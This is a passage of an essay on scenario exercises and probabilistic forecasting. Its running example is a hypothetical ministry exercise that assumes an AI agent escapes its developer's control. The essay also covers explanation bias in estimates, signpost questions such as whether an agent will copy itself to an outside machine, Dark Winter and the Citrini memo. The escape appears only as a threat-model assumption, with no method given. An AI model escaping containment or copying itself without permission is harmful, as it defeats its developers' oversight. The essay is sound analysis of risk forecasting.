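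The second explanation also seems to have made people think of teams they hadn't been asked to explain. Those who had explained the Cardinals or the Cubs expected the Philadelphia Phillies to finish second on average, while those who had explained only the Expos expected them to finish third. The Phillies were leading at the time and went on to win. The difference in predictions fits Koehler's view that people who assume one outcome stop looking at the others.

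In another of the experiments, 548 students predicted a football match between two fictional schools. Students who explained a narrow win for one team and then a big win for the same team were no more biased towards it than the control group. So having officials explain a second, different escape might be enough to reduce their bias. An organiser would be unwise to rely on that, because listing more ways for an agent to escape can also raise estimates through unpacking.

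A second explanation returns estimates to where they would have been without the first, but those estimates may themselves be wrong. The baseball control group gave the Expos a 46% chance but ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they had given the Phillies 46% too, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams. The officials' estimates may also have been wrong before the session, and the base rate is used to check for this. Adding a second explanation was tested on participants who had spent minutes on their first and whose estimates were near 50%. Nobody knows whether the method works as well after a day of role-play, or on an estimate near 3%.

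Hirt and Markman also describe earlier studies that show why announcing the end of the assumption is probably not enough. In a 1977 study, people read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later do something, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. A 1984 study found that telling people to be unbiased did not reduce their bias, but making them consider the opposite did. Motivation worked better in a 1995 study, where people judged evidence more fairly when they expected to justify their answers to others. The organiser could therefore tell officials that they will have to explain any change to a colleague who did not take part.

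### Five officials after the exercise

Suppose five of the fifteen officials complete all six steps for the escape.

| Official | Before | At the close | Six weeks later | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 3% | 4% | 4% | The developer confirmed that nobody monitors customers' accounts |
| Ben | 2% | 6% | 2% | "I can see exactly how it would happen" |
| Chloe | 4% | 4% | 4% | None |
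| Dev | 10% | 6% | 6% | He had not known that all 12 containment failures ended within a day |
| Ewa | 1% | 5% | 5% | Everyone at the table seemed worried |
| Average | 4% | 5% | 4.2% | |

The participants' reasons suggest that the exercise did not uncover a greater danger, but readers would conclude that it had if the organiser reported only the average estimates at the start and the close. Amara's and Dev's changes look justified, although Dev's estimate went down, because each can name a fact that would also interest someone who hadn't taken part. Ben can point only to how vivid the story was, and his estimate fell back to 2% once he had been away from it for a while.

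Ewa's estimate stayed at 5%, so a check on whether changes last would not have caught it. Hirt and Markman mention a 1983 study in which, a week after explaining theories, people were still more confident in them. Ewa's colleagues had all played the same scenario, so their worry was little evidence about the world. She would have had a better reason for her estimate if the organiser had shown her the private estimates that the other four made before the session, which averaged 4.75% and did not come from the exercise.

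Chloe heard the same news about customers' accounts as Amara but kept her estimate at 4%. The organiser should ask her why. If she already knew the news, 4% may be right, but if she forgot to take it into account, her estimate is as doubtful as the rise in Ben's.

If the organiser counts only the changes with a good reason, the estimates are 4%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 1%, and the average is 3.4%. The new information in the exercise lowered the average, even though the average of the raw figures rose. The organiser can tell Ben and Ewa what she doubts about their answers, let them reconsider, and publish the original figures with the reasons, but she shouldn't quietly correct the answers herself. With only five people, one person can also move the average a lot. Dev's change alone lowered it by 0.8 points.

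### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

A second estimate after six weeks comes too soon to show who was right, and the ministry would rather not wait 18 months. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners imagine several different futures, then write short-term questions whose answers would be more likely in one future than in another. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. As the answers arrive, the planners see which future is becoming more likely. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method, calls such questions "signposts".

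The questions have to be narrow so that someone can score them. The slides recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a person who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that a question precise enough to settle is usually too narrow to be the one people care about. Tetlock therefore proposed clusters of precise questions that together give some evidence about the broader one.

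The ministry could ask whether, by 30 June, any developer will report that an agent copied itself to an outside machine without permission. Suppose the chance of a report is 60% if a week-long escape is going to happen within the 18 months, and 20% if it is not. Starting from 3%, a report would raise the probability of the escape to

(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 8.5%

If nobody reports such a case, the probability falls to 1.5%. If someone does, a second yes to a question with the same figures would raise the probability from 8.5% to about 22%, but only if the two answers are independent within each possible future. If both answers depend on the same brief problem at one developer, the second adds very little evidence.

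A question that would probably be answered "yes" in either future is a poor signpost, however alarming it sounds. The organiser should write down the 60% and the 20% in advance, because people who have seen a frightening headline can easily persuade themselves that it was a sign of the escape. She also needs questions that would point to the quiet futures, such as whether developers will stop every escape attempt in a public test. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which cites the essay, adds that the forces most worth asking about are both important to the policy and uncertain.

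The tournaments are good evidence that people can forecast individual questions, but weaker evidence for the proposal as a whole. The proposal also depends on whether planners have chosen questions whose answers would differ between the futures they are considering.

### Why "plausible" is not enough

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story and then measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in such vague terms.

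Researchers took 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that its verbal category covers, then recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much the average error increased.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in American intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
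| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are so large partly because their original errors were small, and because a few questions raise the average. Their median increases were about 2%, 55% and 142%.

A report that calls some events plausible and others implausible also uses only two categories, though the researchers did not test the word "plausible". Specialists disagree about what it means, so readers can't tell where one category ends and the other begins.

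The ministry can't assume from this study that its officials' 3% is much more accurate than a word would be. The study's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas the ministry is looking 18 months ahead. The researchers also simulated the use of words by rounding existing numerical forecasts, instead of assigning some people to forecast in words. For forecasts between 0% and 14%, which includes the escape, rounding to the middle of the range made ordinary forecasters' average score 3.4% worse but their median score slightly better.

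The minister needs a numerical estimate because the decision about the agreement with the cloud companies depends on thresholds of 1% and 3%. The intelligence guidelines use "remote" for everything from 1% to 5%, so a minister who reads that word can't tell whether the probability is above or below 3%, and has no way to choose. If the officials are unsure of their number, they can give a range and the evidence for it.

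### Dark Winter

Levine feared in 1964 that readers would treat game results as evidence. Two later scenarios show how an assumption can look like a finding, and how hard it is to establish afterwards what a scenario caused.

In June 2001, former American officials and other public figures took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. In the scenario, terrorists infected about 3,000 people in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia, and the government had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. In the worst-case projection shown to players, the fourth generation of infections would reach three million people and a million would die if containment failed.

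The figure of three million depends on one assumption, that each infected person infects ten others (3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10). The designers based this rate on outbreaks that travellers had started in Europe. Other researchers thought it was too high. Late in 2001, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control used a rate of three in a model of a smallpox attack. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, working in Britain, estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6 for a population with little immunity.

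| People infected by each case | Cases in the fourth generation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81,000 |
| 6 | 648,000 |
| 10 | 3,000,000 |

Gani and Leach also found that hospitals had roughly doubled early transmission in Europe, so a transmission rate of ten is defensible for the start of an outbreak, but much harder to defend when sustained for three generations. Anyone who quotes the three million as what a smallpox attack would do is repeating the result of an assumption the designers chose. The vaccine shortage is a better finding, because the real stockpile was also far too small for the population, whichever transmission rate is right.

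Both admirers and critics have credited Dark Winter with shaping American policy. The timing is consistent with this but does not establish it. Later in 2001 the government ordered enough vaccine for everyone in the country, and in December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and these decisions, and could have led the government to buy vaccine even without the exercise.

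### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and its co-author, Alap Shah, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a memo written as if in June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. The preface, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

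On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. Some commentators cautiously linked the falls to the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall "may have been the first partly caused by" self-published fiction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He thought the memo might have contributed but added that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, wrote that the memo had "seemingly sparked" the volatility.

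Investors had other reasons to sell that day. The Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) attributed the fall to President Trump's new tariffs and worries about AI, without mentioning Citrini. RTHK's *Wall Street stocks slump on AI, tariff concerns* (2026) gave similar causes. *Stock Market Update* attributed IBM's 13% loss to news that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise old business software. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* reported that American Express fell 7.2% after research on the risk of widespread job losses from AI. That description fits the memo, which is some evidence that the memo affected American Express's stock. Overall, these reports suggest that the memo may have contributed to the market's fall, but they don't show that it caused it.

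Even if the memo had caused the whole fall, investors need not have read it as a forecast. If share prices reflect expected values and the crisis would cut them by 38%, investors would need to raise its probability by only about 2.6 percentage points (1/38), for example from 2% to 4.6%, for prices to fall by 1%. They may not have had good reason to do so, since Krugman pointed out that the memo contained no news, but an investor could still have met a sound argument in it for the first time.

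Critics doubted the argument in Citrini (2026), which described "a feedback loop with no natural brake", in which companies lay off workers, spend the savings on AI and then lay off more. The scenario depends heavily on this assumption, as Dark Winter does on its ten infections. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's reply that such fast automation would raise demand for computing power, and therefore its price, until human workers were cheaper for some tasks, which would act as a brake. Krugman argued that higher productivity would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. Citadel also mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of work "from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". This is a fair criticism of some readers, but not of Citrini, which had denied making a prediction.

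Like *AI 2027*, the memo has a detailed timetable, and some of its entries would make good forecasting questions. In Citrini's scenario, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, and weekly claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027. An ordinary recession could produce either figure, so neither would be strong evidence for the scenario. The memo also describes openings for office jobs collapsing while those in construction and healthcare hold steady and spending on AI keeps growing. That combination would be stronger evidence because it is less likely in an ordinary recession. If Citrini had published probabilities for such questions, readers could have checked those as well as the story.

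### A misleading sentence and its correction

The ministry's organiser can't control how people will quote her report, but she can avoid writing the sentence they would most like to quote:

> The exercise showed that an escape by an AI agent is a plausible threat for which the country is unprepared.

The exercise could not show anything about the threat, because the officials had agreed to assume it. Some readers will take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely". "Unprepared" turns a few gaps in one ministry's plans into a verdict on the whole country. A better version separates what the officials assumed, what they found and what they believe:

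In the exercise, fifteen officials assumed that an AI agent had spread beyond its developer's control. They found that the ministry and the central bank each expected the other to warn the banks. The exercise did not test how likely an escape is. Before it began, five of the officials privately estimated the chance of an escape within the next 18 months that takes a week to contain. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 4%. The average was 5% at the close of the exercise and 4.2% six weeks later. Four of the five changed their estimates during the exercise, and two of the four could name new evidence for the change.
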